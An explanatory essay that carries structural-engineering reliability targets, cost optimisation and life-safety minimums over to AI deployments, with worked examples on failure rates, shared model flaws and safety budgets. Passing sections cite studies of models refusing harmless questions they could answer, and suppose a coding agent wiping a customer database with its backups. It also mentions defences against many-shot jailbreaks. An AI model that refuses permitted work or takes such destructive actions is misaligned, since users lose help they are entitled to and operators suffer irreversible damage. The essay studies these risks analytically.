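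Vrouwenvelder's conditional failure rate is the chance that a wall fails in a given year if it has lasted until then. Without corrosion, this rate fell throughout the 75 years, although no wall became stronger. Walls with bad soil tended to fail early, so a growing share of the survivors had good soil. Likewise, if a real wall has carried heavy loads for thirty years, its soil is probably better than the designer had to allow for.

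Corrosion can offset the fall in failure rate that comes from evidence of survival. With the corrosion curve that fits the most heavily stressed part of the Rotterdam wall, the failure rate was still falling slightly after 75 years. With the faster curves, it eventually began to rise because the loss of steel outweighed the evidence from survival. Roubos and colleagues also varied which source of uncertainty was largest. When it was the loads, the annual β hardly changed over time, as expected if years are independent, but when it was the soil, β rose during the early years.

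The port's traditional check, a factor of safety, takes no account of survival. Under that check, a wall with heavy corrosion would need repair or replacement after 49 years, whereas the annual β reached its minimum only after 72. But the simulation left out earthquakes and other accidental loads. A wall's survival is no evidence that it can withstand an earthquake if it has never been through one, and the researchers warn that past service may be a poor guide where loads are rare.

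*Target reliability indices for existing quay walls* (Roubos, Allaix and colleagues, 2019) gives figures for a new wall designed for the lowest total cost. The wall's annual β is 3.4 in the first year and 4.1 in the fiftieth, so failure is about sixteen times as likely in the first year as in the last. Over the fifty years β is 2.8, a failure probability of about 1 in 400. Applying the formula for independent years to the first-year value would give a fifty-year probability of 1 in 60, more than six times too high.

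Real walls seem to behave similarly. *Risk-based target reliability indices for quay walls* (Roubos, Steenbergen and colleagues, 2018) reports that most failures unrelated to natural disasters were discovered during construction or in the first year after completion. Dams are a more extreme case, since many dam failures happen when the reservoir is first filled. For quay walls, Roubos and colleagues put the equivalent of k at roughly 20 years for steel failure and 30 for soil failure, so fifty years count as about two independent trials.

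### A year or a lifetime

Engineers disagree about which reference period a code should use. *The target reliability of the eurocodes* points out that the Eurocodes don't specify which of their two periods to calculate for, and concludes that it must be the service time, normally fifty years. *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design* recommends one year. In *Target reliability of new and existing structures*, Steenbergen, Rózsás and Vrouwenvelder also prefer annual targets, and make them independent of the design working life.

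The best argument for annual targets comes from structures that deteriorate with age. Every lorry that crosses a steel bridge adds a little fatigue damage, so the annual β starts high and falls. Such a bridge could meet a fifty-year target because its first decades are very safe, even if its last years are dangerous, and that early safety does not protect people who cross in year 50. De Vries and colleagues argue that this may leave society with an unacceptable risk at the end of the period.

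The JCSS code allows short-lived structures to be less safe per year. For a service life of less than about ten years, engineers may lower β by half a class or a whole class. If a class means one column of the nine-cell table, lowering β by a whole class would take an ordinary building from 4.2 to 3.7 and raise its permitted annual failure probability about tenfold. The quay-wall research supports a lower β for short lives. Roubos and colleagues found that the most economical β drops steeply once a wall has five years or less of service left, because there is then little time to recover the cost of extra steel.

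The Dutch standard for existing structures, NEN 8700, is stricter. For all but the lowest consequence class, engineers must assess a structure as if it will last at least 15 more years, even if they expect it to last less. An owner therefore can't get a lighter assessment by promising to demolish the building soon.

### What to count for an AI system

The unit of exposure is the quantity against which failures are counted, which can be time or something else. The quay-wall engineers also needed a unit of length. Failures there typically affect 25 to 50 metres of wall, so the engineers calculated a failure probability for each 40-metre section. They treated the sections as largely independent, which means that each kilometre of quay has 25 sections that could fail separately.

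Other industries use whatever unit fits their hazard. Aviation uses the flight hour, and the British nuclear regulator uses the plant-year. Koessler and colleagues report that the regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Their own sample threshold for AI limits how much a system may increase the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage, but it gives no period or unit. A regulator would have to add one before anybody could check whether a system meets the threshold.

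The obvious unit of exposure for AI is the request, which suits harm caused by a single answer, such as a wrong dose in a hospital's app. For agents the task is a better unit, because an agent may make a thousand requests to finish one task, and the customer wants to know whether the task will end in damage. If each request has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of doing serious damage, a task of a thousand requests has a chance of about 1 in 100. A developer could also halve the failure rate per request by splitting each step in two, without making anyone safer.

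A user-hour, like a flight hour, measures the risk to each person who uses the system. At one serious harm per 100 million user-hours, somebody who talks to a chatbot for an hour a day has about a 4 in a million chance of serious harm each year, however many other users there are. For the waterworks, a model-year, meaning one installed system running for a year, is more natural because the residents make no requests but drink the water every day. The broadest unit is a year of the whole fleet, which covers every copy of the model wherever it runs.

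The same number can represent very different failure rates in different units. Aviation allows one failure in a billion hours. If a request takes ten seconds, a copy of the system that is always busy handles 360 requests an hour, so one failure in a billion requests is 360 times the hourly rate that aviation allows.

### A billion requests a day

Suppose a service answers a billion requests a day, and each has a 10⁻⁹ chance of a serious failure. The expected number of failures is then one a day. If failures are independent, the chance of a day without one is about 37%.

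Now suppose a regulator takes the JCSS target for an ordinary office, 10⁻⁵ a year, and applies it to the whole deployment. The service answers 3.65 × 10¹¹ requests a year. With independent failures, the annual probability is roughly the number of requests times the probability per request, so each request may fail with a probability of at most

10⁻⁵ / (3.65 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁷

This is about 36 million times stricter than 10⁻⁹. A service that met it would run for an average of 100,000 years before its first failure. No developer could confirm such a rate just by counting failures in tests.

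A fixed cap on failures across a whole fleet would be odd for most kinds of failure. Structural codes set a target for each building and do not cap the number of collapses in a country. Ten million ordinary buildings at 10⁻⁵ a year would give a hundred calculated collapses annually. Codes can work this way because each building has its own uses and mainly endangers the people in or near it. The same is largely true of a chatbot that occasionally gives one user bad advice. If the number of users doubles, so do the benefits and the harm, and a fixed cap would force a popular service to be safer per request than an unpopular one.

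For help with a nerve agent, it makes sense to cap the chance of at least one such event in a year across the fleet. A single success could kill thousands of people other than the user, and the harm to them is no smaller because the model also answered a billion harmless questions that day.

### One flaw in every copy

The figure of 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ holds only if failures are independent, and many AI failures will not be. Steel beams from the same mill differ slightly, but copies of a model are identical, so they share any flaw. In the quay-wall simulation, the soil was set once for each wall, and the loads changed every year. In an AI fleet, the model is set once for all copies, which then receive a billion new requests a day.

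Two hypothetical services each answer a billion requests a day. In the first, each request independently has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing. In the second, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model has a hidden flaw that makes it fail on one request in 10 million. Without the flaw, it never fails.

| | Independent failures | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure probability per request | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁹ |
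| Expected failures per day | 1 | 1 (0 without the flaw, 100 with it) |
| Chance of any failure in a year | practically 100% | 1% |
| Failures in a year that has any | about 365 | about 36,500 |

The two services have the same average accident rate, so both would meet or miss the same per-request target. But the first has a small, steady number of accidents that an insurer could budget for, while the second will most likely have none but could have a hundred a day.

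In the extreme case, a flaw affects every copy at once. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that on one day of the coming year every copy misreads the date and gets all its answers wrong. The annual failure probability for the whole fleet is then 10⁻⁵, which just meets the target. The average failure probability per request is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁹ / (3.65 × 10¹¹), or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. This is a billion times the limit from the independent case, because the annual target counts that day's billion failures as one event.

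For a shared flaw, the developer has to show that the model is unlikely to contain it, and this probability doesn't depend on the number of requests. A target of 10⁻⁵ is hard to demonstrate, but it is far less strict than 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. But a billion simultaneous failures do far more harm than one, so the event belongs in a higher consequence class and probably needs a lower target than an office building.

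Independent failures need a target per request or per task, while shared flaws need one per model or per year for the whole fleet. Most models will need both kinds of target. Roubos and colleagues similarly divide the failure probability of a quay wall into a part present from the start and a part that each further year adds.

### Models that last for months

Developers often replace a model within months, far sooner than the ten years in the JCSS rule on short service lives. That rule is a weak precedent for giving the model a more lenient target, because the next model usually takes over the same job for the same people. Similarly, a town that puts up a new temporary grandstand every summer exposes its spectators to risk for as many summers as a town with a permanent one.

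A target per model lifetime would make matters worse. EN 1990 allows an ordinary building a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000 over fifty years. If each model had the same allowance for its lifetime and lasted six months, a service would use a hundred models in fifty years, and its total failure probability would be about 0.7%, a hundred times that of the building. An annual target for the service, whichever model it runs on, avoids this problem.

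Whether a system's operating record must start again after each update depends on how much of the old evidence still applies. Dutch engineers are writing a standard that addresses this for quay walls, and *On the development of NEN8994* (van der Krogt, Roubos and colleagues, 2025) sets out when an owner may count a wall's past survival as evidence that it is safe. The wall must not have changed significantly, apart from wear, and the loads must follow the same pattern as before. The owner also needs evidence that the wall has not come close to failing, such as the absence of cracks or unusual deformation.

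An AI update can easily break the first condition. Retraining a model may change its behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, so months of good service by the old version are weaker evidence about the new one. Suppose each new version has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying a serious flaw that all copies share. If the model stays the same for a year, the annual probability of such a flaw is 0.1%. With monthly versions whose flaws are independent, it rises to about 1.2%. If the versions are so similar that every four in a row count as one trial, the year contains three trials and the probability is about 0.3%. This is the same n/k as for buildings, with months in place of years. An update that only corrects a known error might not count as a new trial, but the developer would have to show that nothing else had changed.

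The period of service that counts as evidence can also restart without an update. If a company gives its email assistant access to the payroll system, the model is the same but the load is new. Past service is also evidence only about the kinds of failure that somebody would have noticed.

Frequent replacement also means that a service spends much of its time newly released, the period when quay walls have their highest failure rate. An annual average could hide a high failure rate in the first week after each release, so a target for AI may need a shorter reference period alongside the annual one. Roubos and colleagues recommend loading a new quay wall close to its design load right after completion, when the owner can still act on the result. A developer can similarly release a model to 1% of its users first. At a billion requests a day, the flaw in the table would then cause about one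 failure a day instead of a hundred, and the chance of seeing none in a week would be about 1 in 1,000. A flaw triggered only by a particular date or a rare kind of request could still go unnoticed, as could a weakness in a wall that has never been through an earthquake.

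## The cost of safety and the optimal failure probability

The right target depends on the relative cost of safety, the other axis of the JCSS table, as well as on how bad a failure would be and the period over which it is counted. At the optimal failure probability, a little more safety would cost as much as the losses it prevents.

Vrouwenvelder observes that most national and regional codes do not explicitly consider the cost of safety, although it may be an unstated factor when they set lower requirements for existing buildings than for new ones.

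### The cheapest design over time

The standard method comes from Rüdiger Rackwitz, an engineer at the Technical University of Munich. His *Risk Control and Optimization for Structural Facilities* (2003) values a structure at its benefit minus the cost of building it and the expected cost of its failure. He treats the benefit as independent of the safety margin, since thicker columns don't make an office more useful, so the best design is the one with the lowest total cost.

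Köhler follows Rackwitz and describes the design by a single number, p, which multiplies the strength. The structure fails when pR is smaller than S, so a design with p = 3 is twice as strong as one with p = 1.5. The expected total cost, in today's money, is

E[C_tot] = (C₀ + C_I·p) + (C₀ + C_I·p + H)·Pf(p)/γ + (C₀ + C_I·p + D)·ω/γ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C₀ | the part of the construction cost that doesn't depend on p, such as design work, windows and lifts |
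| C_I | the cost of raising p by one |
| H | the loss from a failure beyond the cost of rebuilding, including damage, interrupted business and compensation for injuries and deaths |
| Pf(p) | the annual failure probability of a design with strength factor p |
| γ | the annual interest rate after inflation (not a partial factor here) |
| ω | the obsolescence rate, meaning the yearly chance that the owner replaces the structure for some reason other than failure |
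| D | the cost of demolition |

The first bracket is the cost of building. The second is the cost of a failure, in which the owner loses H and has to build again. Multiplying this cost by Pf gives the expected cost per year, and dividing by γ converts that yearly cost, continued forever, into its present value. At 3% interest, for example, €3,000 a year forever is worth €100,000 now. The last bracket treats obsolescence the same way, with ω as its yearly rate. For a building with an expected life of fifty years, ω is 1/50, or 2% a year.

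The formula assumes that the owner always rebuilds to the same design. Rackwitz considers this the natural assumption for infrastructure, because a town that has lost its bridge still needs one.

To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to p to zero. Two simplifications help. The failure probability is far smaller than γ + ω, and the cost of the extra strength is small compared with C₀. What remains is

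−dPf/dp ≈ C_I·(γ + ω) / (C₀ + H)

The left side is how much the annual failure probability falls when p rises a little. Multiplying both sides by C₀ + H turns the left into the yearly losses that the extra strength prevents and the right into its yearly cost. That cost is the interest on the money spent plus the expense of adding the extra strength again to each replacement building.

Demolition costs have dropped out because they are the same for strong and weak designs. Pf affects the optimum only through its slope, so causes of failure that extra strength can't influence, such as gross human error, don't change the optimum. The interest rate has a large effect. With no interest and no obsolescence, the right side would be zero, and the cheapest design would be a perfectly safe one, which is impossible to build. Rackwitz therefore concludes that the interest rate must be clearly above zero.

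The cheapest design can put too many lives at risk. *Optimal and acceptable reliabilities for structural design* (Fischer, Barnardo-Viljoen and colleagues, 2019) therefore combines the cost optimum with a separate minimum reliability for life safety.

### A building that costs €20 million

Suppose that R and S for a building each have a median of 1 and follow a lognormal distribution, so their logarithms are normally distributed. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 0.15 for the strength and 0.30 for the load. Köhler uses the same two values in his course slides to plot optimal targets. Suppose also that C_I is 0.02C₀, H is 3C₀ and γ + ω is 0.05. If C₀ is €20 million, each unit of p costs €400,000 and a failure costs €80 million, including rebuilding.

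The uncertainty in the two logarithms combines to

ζ = √[ln(1 + 0.15²) + ln(1 + 0.30²)] = 0.329

The reliability index is then β = ln(p)/ζ, and the slope −dPf/dp is φ(β)/(p·ζ), where φ(β) is the height of the standard bell curve at β. At the optimum, the slope must equal 0.02 × 0.05 / 4, or 0.00025. Trial and error gives p = 3.5 and β = 3.8. The annual failure probability is 7.1 × 10⁻⁵, about 1 in 14,000.

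| p | β | Annual failure probability | Yearly cost of strength | Expected yearly loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | €60,000 | €34,000 | €94,000 |
| 3.5 | 3.8 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | €70,000 | €5,700 | €75,700 |
| 4.0 | 4.2 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | €80,000 | €1,000 | €81,000 |

Half a unit too little strength costs about €18,000 a year, compared with about €5,000 for half a unit too much.

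The result depends mainly on the cost ratio, (C₀ + H) divided by C_I(γ + ω), which is 4,000 here. Each tenfold change in the ratio changes the optimal failure probability about tenfold in the opposite direction. If the ratio is ten times larger, because failure costs more or strength is cheaper, the optimal β rises to 4.3 and the failure probability drops to 7.5 × 10⁻⁶. If the ratio is ten times smaller, β is 3.2 and the probability is 6.8 × 10⁻⁴.

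The reason is that, near the optimum, cutting the failure probability by a given proportion costs roughly the same amount each time. A convenient proportion is an e-fold cut, which divides the probability by 2.718. For this building, an e-fold cut costs about €114,000 in construction, or €5,700 a year at 5%. That is also the expected yearly loss in the middle row of the table. Dividing €5,700 by the €80 million cost of failure gives the optimal probability, 7.1 × 10⁻⁵.

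Running the same calculation backwards helps interpret "large", "normal" and "small", which the JCSS table leaves undefined. With failure costs of 3C₀, the building has a ρ of 4 and belongs in the middle column, where the targets for large, normal and small costs of safety are 3.3, 4.2 and 4.4. If the other inputs stay the same, these targets are optimal when C_I is about 14%, 0.4% and 0.14% of C₀, respectively. The large value is about forty times the normal one, which is less than three times the small one. A C_I of 2% of C₀ falls between the large and normal rows, whose failure probabilities differ by a factor of about fifty.

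One target for a whole building is also wasteful, because some parts are cheap to strengthen and others hold up many people. De Koker and Elvin (2018), in *Risk-based member reliability in structural design*, calculated an optimal β for each part of a small South African truss bridge and a three-storey concrete building. The optimum depended mostly on the ratio of the owner's liability if the part failed to the part's cost. In the concrete building, they put the liability at 10 million rand for a floor slab and 30 million for a ground-floor column, because the column's collapse would bring down parts of every storey above it. If a building is below its optimum, they advise strengthening the parts with the highest ratio first.

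### A coding agent on live systems

Suppose a software company lets an AI agent change code and settings on systems that its customers are using. Failure here means at least one serious incident in a year, for instance the agent wiping a customer database together with its backups. All the figures in this example are assumptions:

- Without any special precautions, the yearly failure probability P₀ is 20%.
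- Each e-fold cut in that probability costs k = $2 million a year. (This k is a sum of money, not the number of years in the n/k formula.)
- A failure costs H, which is either $200 million or $20 billion, everything included.

If the company spends c dollars a year on safety, the failure probability is P₀·e^(−c/k), and the total yearly cost is

c + H·P₀·e^(−c/k)

The derivative is zero when H·P₀·e^(−c/k) = k. The optimal failure probability is therefore

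P* = k/H

This is the building formula again, with yearly spending in place of interest and obsolescence.

| | Loss of $200 million | Loss of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal yearly failure probability | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |
| Yearly spending on safety | $6.0 million | $15.2 million |
| Expected yearly loss that remains | $2 million | $2 million |

If the loss from a failure is a hundred times as large, the optimal failure probability is a hundredth as high, but the optimal safety budget is only two and a half times as large. If a failure cost less than $10 million, the optimal budget would be zero.

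The weakest assumption is that k is constant. The first precautions, such as taking away the agent's permission to delete backups, may cost almost nothing and remove much of the risk. Later ones are likely to cost more and reduce the risk less. In that case, the formula still works if k is the cost of the last e-fold cut in failure probability, rather than the average cost per e-fold cut.

Money may also be unable to remove some of the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the same reasoning to human extinction. He assumes that the risk falls exponentially with spending, as in the coding example, but only down to a floor. His baseline is a 1% chance of extinction from AI at the end of a decade, half of which spending could eliminate. He values a life at $10 million, as American agencies typically do, and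 assumes that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy in his model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which still leaves a risk of 0.67%.

With a floor, the optimal failure probability for the coding agent becomes the floor plus k/H. If no amount of spending on precautions can remove the last 0.1 percentage points of yearly risk, and the loss is $20 billion, the company faces an expected loss of $20 million a year from that part alone. If the agent isn't worth more than that, the company should take away its access to live systems, much as JCSS would leave some structures unbuilt.

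Jones's results also show why a safety budget is a poor measure of safety. When he makes spending less effective, so that a year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk, optimal spending falls to 7.2% of GDP because each dollar buys too little, and the remaining risk is 0.93%. When he makes it more effective, so that a year's GDP removes 80%, optimal spending also falls, to 12.5%, because less money is enough, and the remaining risk is 0.57%. A company that spends less on safety than its rivals may have better methods, or it may have given up on expensive ones.

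### When uncertainty is very large

JCSS advises engineers to accept a lower reliability class when the load or the strength is very uncertain, with a coefficient of variation above 40%, as in many earthquakes and accidents, because the extra cost of high reliability would be "prohibitive". When both coefficients are below 10%, it advises choosing a higher class, because doing so takes very little effort.

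The €20 million building shows how this works. The costs stay the same in each row below, and only the variation changes.

| Variation of strength and load | Optimal p | Optimal β | Annual failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 and 0.08 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.15 and 0.30 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.15 and 0.60 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

Raising β from 3.4 to 3.8 costs about €150,000 when the load varies by 30% and about €650,000 when it varies by 60%. The increase isn't worth €650,000, but the building in the last row is still twice as strong as the one in the middle row. More uncertainty therefore leads to both more spending on safety and a higher failure probability.

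The precautionary view is that people who don't understand a danger should demand more safety. This is partly compatible with the optimisation. Too little strength costs more than too much, so an engineer who is unsure of the inputs should lean towards the safe side. The same asymmetry applies to the coding agent. With a $200 million loss, a failure probability ten times the optimum costs the company an extra $13.4 million a year, while a tenth of the optimum costs an extra $2.8 million.

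Uncertainty about the size of the loss also makes the target stricter. Köhler points out that the optimum depends only on the expected value of H, which a small chance of an enormous loss can dominate. If an incident has a 90% chance of costing $200 million and a 10% chance of costing $20 billion, the expected loss is $2.18 billion. The optimal probability is then about 9 × 10⁻⁴, about one-eleventh of what it would be if every incident cost $200 million.

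The conflict arises when a loss is permanent. Rackwitz's calculation treats a collapse as an expense, after which the owner rebuilds. Rebuilding is impossible after extinction, and a company may not survive losing all its customers' data. Delay then has a value of its own, because people may learn more about the danger while they can still avoid it. Jones cites a 2024 article by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that it can be best to adopt a transformative technology later if its harms are irreversible.

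Uncertainty doesn't always justify more spending, though. Jones ran his model 10 million times with different values for the size of the risk, the share that spending can remove, the effectiveness of the spending and other inputs. The optimum averaged 8.1% of GDP, about half his baseline figure. This is only a rough guide, because the average of many optima isn't the best choice for somebody who doesn't know which run is true. In a third of the runs the optimum was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Spending on ineffective precautions also leaves less money for effective ones.

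The JCSS rule would create a bad incentive if applied to AI. Engineers can't make earthquakes more regular, so a code that accepts a higher failure probability for them doesn't reward anyone for ignorance. But much of the uncertainty about an AI agent exists because nobody has tested it enough, so a company could qualify for a more lenient target by testing less. It makes more sense to reserve the rule for variation that no one can reduce, such as the strange requests that users will invent, and to require further testing or narrower access where the developer doesn't know how the system behaves.

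### What AI safety measures cost

A safety cost, in the sense of C_I or k, is only what the developer or user gives up to lower the failure probability further. It includes the electricity for a second model that checks the coding agent's commands, but not the electricity for running the agent itself. Safety costs also include testing, monitoring, and losses that are not billed, such as the useful requests that a cautious model refuses, a later release date, or a model that becomes worse at its job.

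Some precautions add almost no delay. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a permission check that decides whether an AI agent may carry out an action. The check adds at most 0.03 milliseconds to model calls that take between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds, which is less than a thirty-thousandth of even the fastest call.

Other defences differ widely in how much time they take. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) compares ways of protecting a model against very long prompts filled with examples of bad behaviour. The quickest adds a single example of safe behaviour at the end of the prompt, which delays an answer by about 0.05 seconds on a small open model. The slowest takes about 7.5 seconds. Two others retrain the model instead, which took 4.2 and 5.5 hours. For an agent that calls the model a thousand times during a task, a delay of 0.05 seconds per call adds up to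 less than a minute, and a delay of 7.5 seconds adds up to over two hours.

Providers usually charge by the token, a fragment of a word, so defences that make a model read or write more text raise the bill. On a collection of ordinary conversations, *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that every defence it tested added text to the input, and that delay and energy use rose in proportion to the text the model wrote. The two defences with the highest overhead were SmoothLLM, which runs several altered copies of each request, and LlamaGuard, which has a separate model screen the conversation. *SafePred* (2026) found a similar pattern among guardrails for agents that operate a computer. Its own method had the best safety scores and used more tokens than the simpler ones, though it was about as fast as its closest rival.

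Users lose something when a model refuses to answer, even if the refusal costs the provider nothing. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested a range of models on sensitive and harmless questions about 16 countries. Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones. In some cases, the model's internal probabilities matched the human data, so it had an answer but refused to give it. Refusal rates did not differ noticeably between larger and smaller models. In two families of models, the gap in refusal rates between sensitive and harmless questions widened with each stage of training, which suggests that developers can influence this loss through their training methods.

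Researchers call the loss of ability caused by safety training a "safety tax". *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several studies in which such training made models worse at reasoning. One of them found a better trade-off when the training examples contained shorter chains of reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) aims to limit this loss by adding artificial texts to the pretraining data, and reports only a marginal effect on general abilities. It also argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety method that is easy to add to their existing training and does little damage to the model's abilities.

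The obsolescence rate ω matters more for AI than for buildings. Suppose a company spends $1 million on safety training for a model that it replaces after six months. Then ω is 2 per year, and at 5% interest the training costs $2.05 million a year. A permission system that also costs $1 million upfront but works for five years, whichever model is running, has an ω of 0.2 and costs $0.25 million a year. If both achieve the same proportional cut in risk, the optimal failure probability is about eight times lower with the permission system. Precautions outside the model therefore have an economic advantage as long as models are replaced quickly.

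Delay can easily be the largest part of the cost of safety. If the coding agent would earn $10 million a month and an extra month of testing cuts the failure probability for the following year by one e-fold, k is at least $10 million, five times the figure in the example. Customers also go a month without the agent's benefits. Jones mentions his earlier result that people may rationally accept fairly large risks to get AI if it lowers mortality from other causes. Rackwitz's formula can leave out the benefit only because a stronger office is just as useful as a weaker one. When safety reduces or delays the benefit, the cost has to include that loss.

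None of these measurements yields a value for k. They are in seconds, tokens or refused questions, and nobody has linked those quantities to a drop in the yearly probability of a serious incident in a real deployment. A structural engineer can get both parts of the ratio from the price of steel and the formula for β. An AI company can measure the burden of a precaution quite accurately, but it has to guess how much the precaution reduces the probability of an incident.

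That is enough for some decisions. By de Koker and Elvin's reasoning, the company should begin with the precautions whose burden is small compared with the loss they might prevent. A permission check that takes 0.03 milliseconds is worth having on any agent that can delete a database, even if the estimate of its effect is wrong by a factor of a hundred. The company would need much better evidence to justify a defence that adds two hours to every task.

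### Who pays

The optimal failure rate also depends on whether it is calculated for society or for an owner. Rackwitz compared the two for a hypothetical structure with a basic construction cost of $1 million and 100 people at risk. For society, he used an interest rate of 1.85% and included the earnings lost through deaths, which he put at $5.8 million for each collapse. The optimal rate was 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ a year. For an owner who paid 5% interest and ignored the deaths, it was 7.1 × 10⁻⁵, about six times as high. Including the lost earnings reduced the owner's optimal rate to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

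The simple formula accounts for nearly all of the difference. The owner's interest rate is 2.7 times society's, and leaving out the deaths divides the counted cost of a failure by about two and a half. Even an owner who pays the full cost of every death therefore chooses a less safe building than society would, because the owner discounts future losses more heavily. Köhler puts the societal interest rate at roughly 2% to 5% and notes that private rates are typically higher.

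Much of the owner's H depends on the law. De Koker and Elvin used the damages an owner would have to pay in South Africa, about 2 million rand for the two people in a vehicle on their bridge. If the courts awarded half as much, the owner's optimal bridge would be weaker, even though a collapse would harm the people on it just as much.

The two columns for the coding agent can describe the same system. Suppose an incident would do $20 billion of damage, mostly to strangers who depend on the affected services, and the company would pay only $200 million before its contracts or bankruptcy protected it from further claims. The optimal failure probability is then 10⁻² for the company and 10⁻⁴ for society. By choosing 10⁻², the company saves $9.2 million a year on precautions but raises the total expected loss from $2 million to $200 million a year.

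Competition makes it harder for one company to improve safety alone. If this company paid the extra $9.2 million, its own expected losses would fall by only about $2 million a year. It would have to raise its prices or accept lower profits, and its agent might also be slower or refuse more requests. Some customers would switch to rivals whose agents still fail with a probability of 10⁻², so part of the risk would move to those rivals' agents.

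Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed to sell shares in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to accept real costs for safety. In his account, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. For a company in that position, the cost of delay counted in k includes the possible loss of the business.

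Jones thinks that without intervention, AI companies will almost certainly make socially inefficient choices. He asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. Stricter liability would affect the formula more directly by raising the company's H, but only up to what the company can pay. A company worth $1 billion has no financial reason to treat a $20 billion loss differently from a $1 billion loss.

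Building codes deal with the problem by taking the choice away from the owner. In Köhler's account, code committees act on behalf of society, and where people's safety is at stake, a private client who wants a different target must show that it doesn't harm society's interests. Every builder has to meet the same code, so a contractor can't underbid competitors by leaving out steel. An AI regulator could similarly calculate the target from society's H and interest rate and apply it to all competitors. It would still need to estimate k, and the companies that know most about their own safety costs would have a reason to exaggerate them.

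## The minimum that protects life

Fischer and colleagues point out that the JCSS targets come from minimising costs, so a structure that meets them may still put too many lives at risk. The 2015 edition of ISO 2394 therefore keeps those targets but adds minimum values. An owner may choose the cheapest design only if it meets the minimum.

The minimum depends on the societal willingness to pay (SWTP), the amount a society can justify spending to save one more statistical life. Some limit is unavoidable because money spent on thicker columns can't be spent on hospitals.

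### The price of a small risk

Engineers usually derive the SWTP from the Life Quality Index, which J. S. Nathwani and two colleagues proposed in 1997. Straub, Lentz and colleagues (2011), in *Life Quality Index for Assessing Risk Acceptance in Geotechnical Engineering*, write it as

L = g^q · l

Here g is the average income per person and l is the remaining life expectancy, averaged over everyone alive and with future years discounted. The exponent q comes from working hours:

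q = (1/s) · w/(1 − w)

where w is the fraction of life that people spend at work and s is labour's share of the economy, about 0.7. The reasoning is that people could earn more by working longer and choose not to, so their hours indicate what free time is worth to them.

A safety measure costs some income and adds some life expectancy. It is acceptable if L doesn't fall. For small changes, this means

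q·(Δg/g) + Δl/l ≥ 0

so a person should give up at most (g/q)·(Δl/l) of income a year. In industrialised countries, lowering everybody's yearly risk of death by 1 in a million lengthens discounted life expectancy by about 15 parts in a million. The SWTP is then roughly 15·g/q.

Suppose the average income is $27,000 and people spend an eighth of their lives at work. Then q is about 0.2, and each person should be willing to pay about $2 a year to remove a 1 in a million risk. A million such people would together pay $2 million and save one life a year on average. Straub and colleagues give $2 million per life saved as typical for industrialised countries.

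Köhler reproduces values from ISO 2394 for several countries, in US dollars adjusted for purchasing power. These are the figures at 3% interest:

| Country | GDP per person, 2008 | SWTP |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | $35,624 | $4.3 million |
| Norway | $49,416 | $3.5 million |
| United States | $42,809 | $2.8 million |
| Brazil | $9,517 | $712,000 |
| Mali | $1,043 | $48,000 |

Australia ranks first even though its income is lower than that of Norway or the United States, so working hours and life expectancy also matter. Raising the interest rate from 2% to 4% lowers each figure by about a fifth.

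Köhler warns against reading these amounts as the value of a person. They come from small changes in the chance of death. Straub and colleagues add that the method applies only to prevention, when nobody knows whose life the money will save. It does not justify ending the search for a trapped miner once the rescue has cost $2.8 million.

### The criterion and the ISO minimum

As before, p is the strength factor, C_I the cost of raising it by one, and ω the yearly chance that the owner replaces the building. With γ_S for society's interest rate and N_F for the expected number of deaths in a failure, a design is acceptable if

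−dPf/dp ≤ C_I·(γ_S + ω) / (SWTP·N_F)

This has the same form as the condition for the cost optimum, with SWTP·N_F in place of the full cost of a failure. A building is too weak if making it slightly stronger would cost less than the SWTP for each life saved. At the minimum acceptable strength, saving one more life would cost exactly the SWTP.

To find N_F, Straub and colleagues multiply the number of people present by the chance that they don't escape and the chance that those who don't escape die. A warning before the collapse lowers N_F and therefore the required strength. Their example is a six-metre-high railway embankment, where a steeper slope saves land and soil but slips more easily. The steepest acceptable slope was 23.8 degrees, with a β of 4.5.

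A cost optimisation that values each death at the societal willingness to pay (SWTP) and uses society's interest rate will always meet the minimum, because it also includes the costs of damage and lost business. The minimum constrains decision-makers who value deaths below the SWTP or use a higher interest rate.

In the earlier example of the €20 million building, a failure costs the owner €80 million and the optimal β is 3.8. One unit of p costs €20,000 a year. We assume an SWTP of €3 million.

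| Expected deaths in a collapse | SWTP·N_F | Minimum β | Highest annual failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | €30 million | 3.6 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | €300 million | 4.1 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The cheapest design is safe enough when 10 deaths are expected, but not when 100 are expected and the owner would pay only a small part of the harm. The owner then has to spend another €150,000 on strength, or about €7,500 a year, which prevents one expected death every two hundred years. The average cost is €1.5 million per life saved, though the last bit of strength costs €3 million per life saved.

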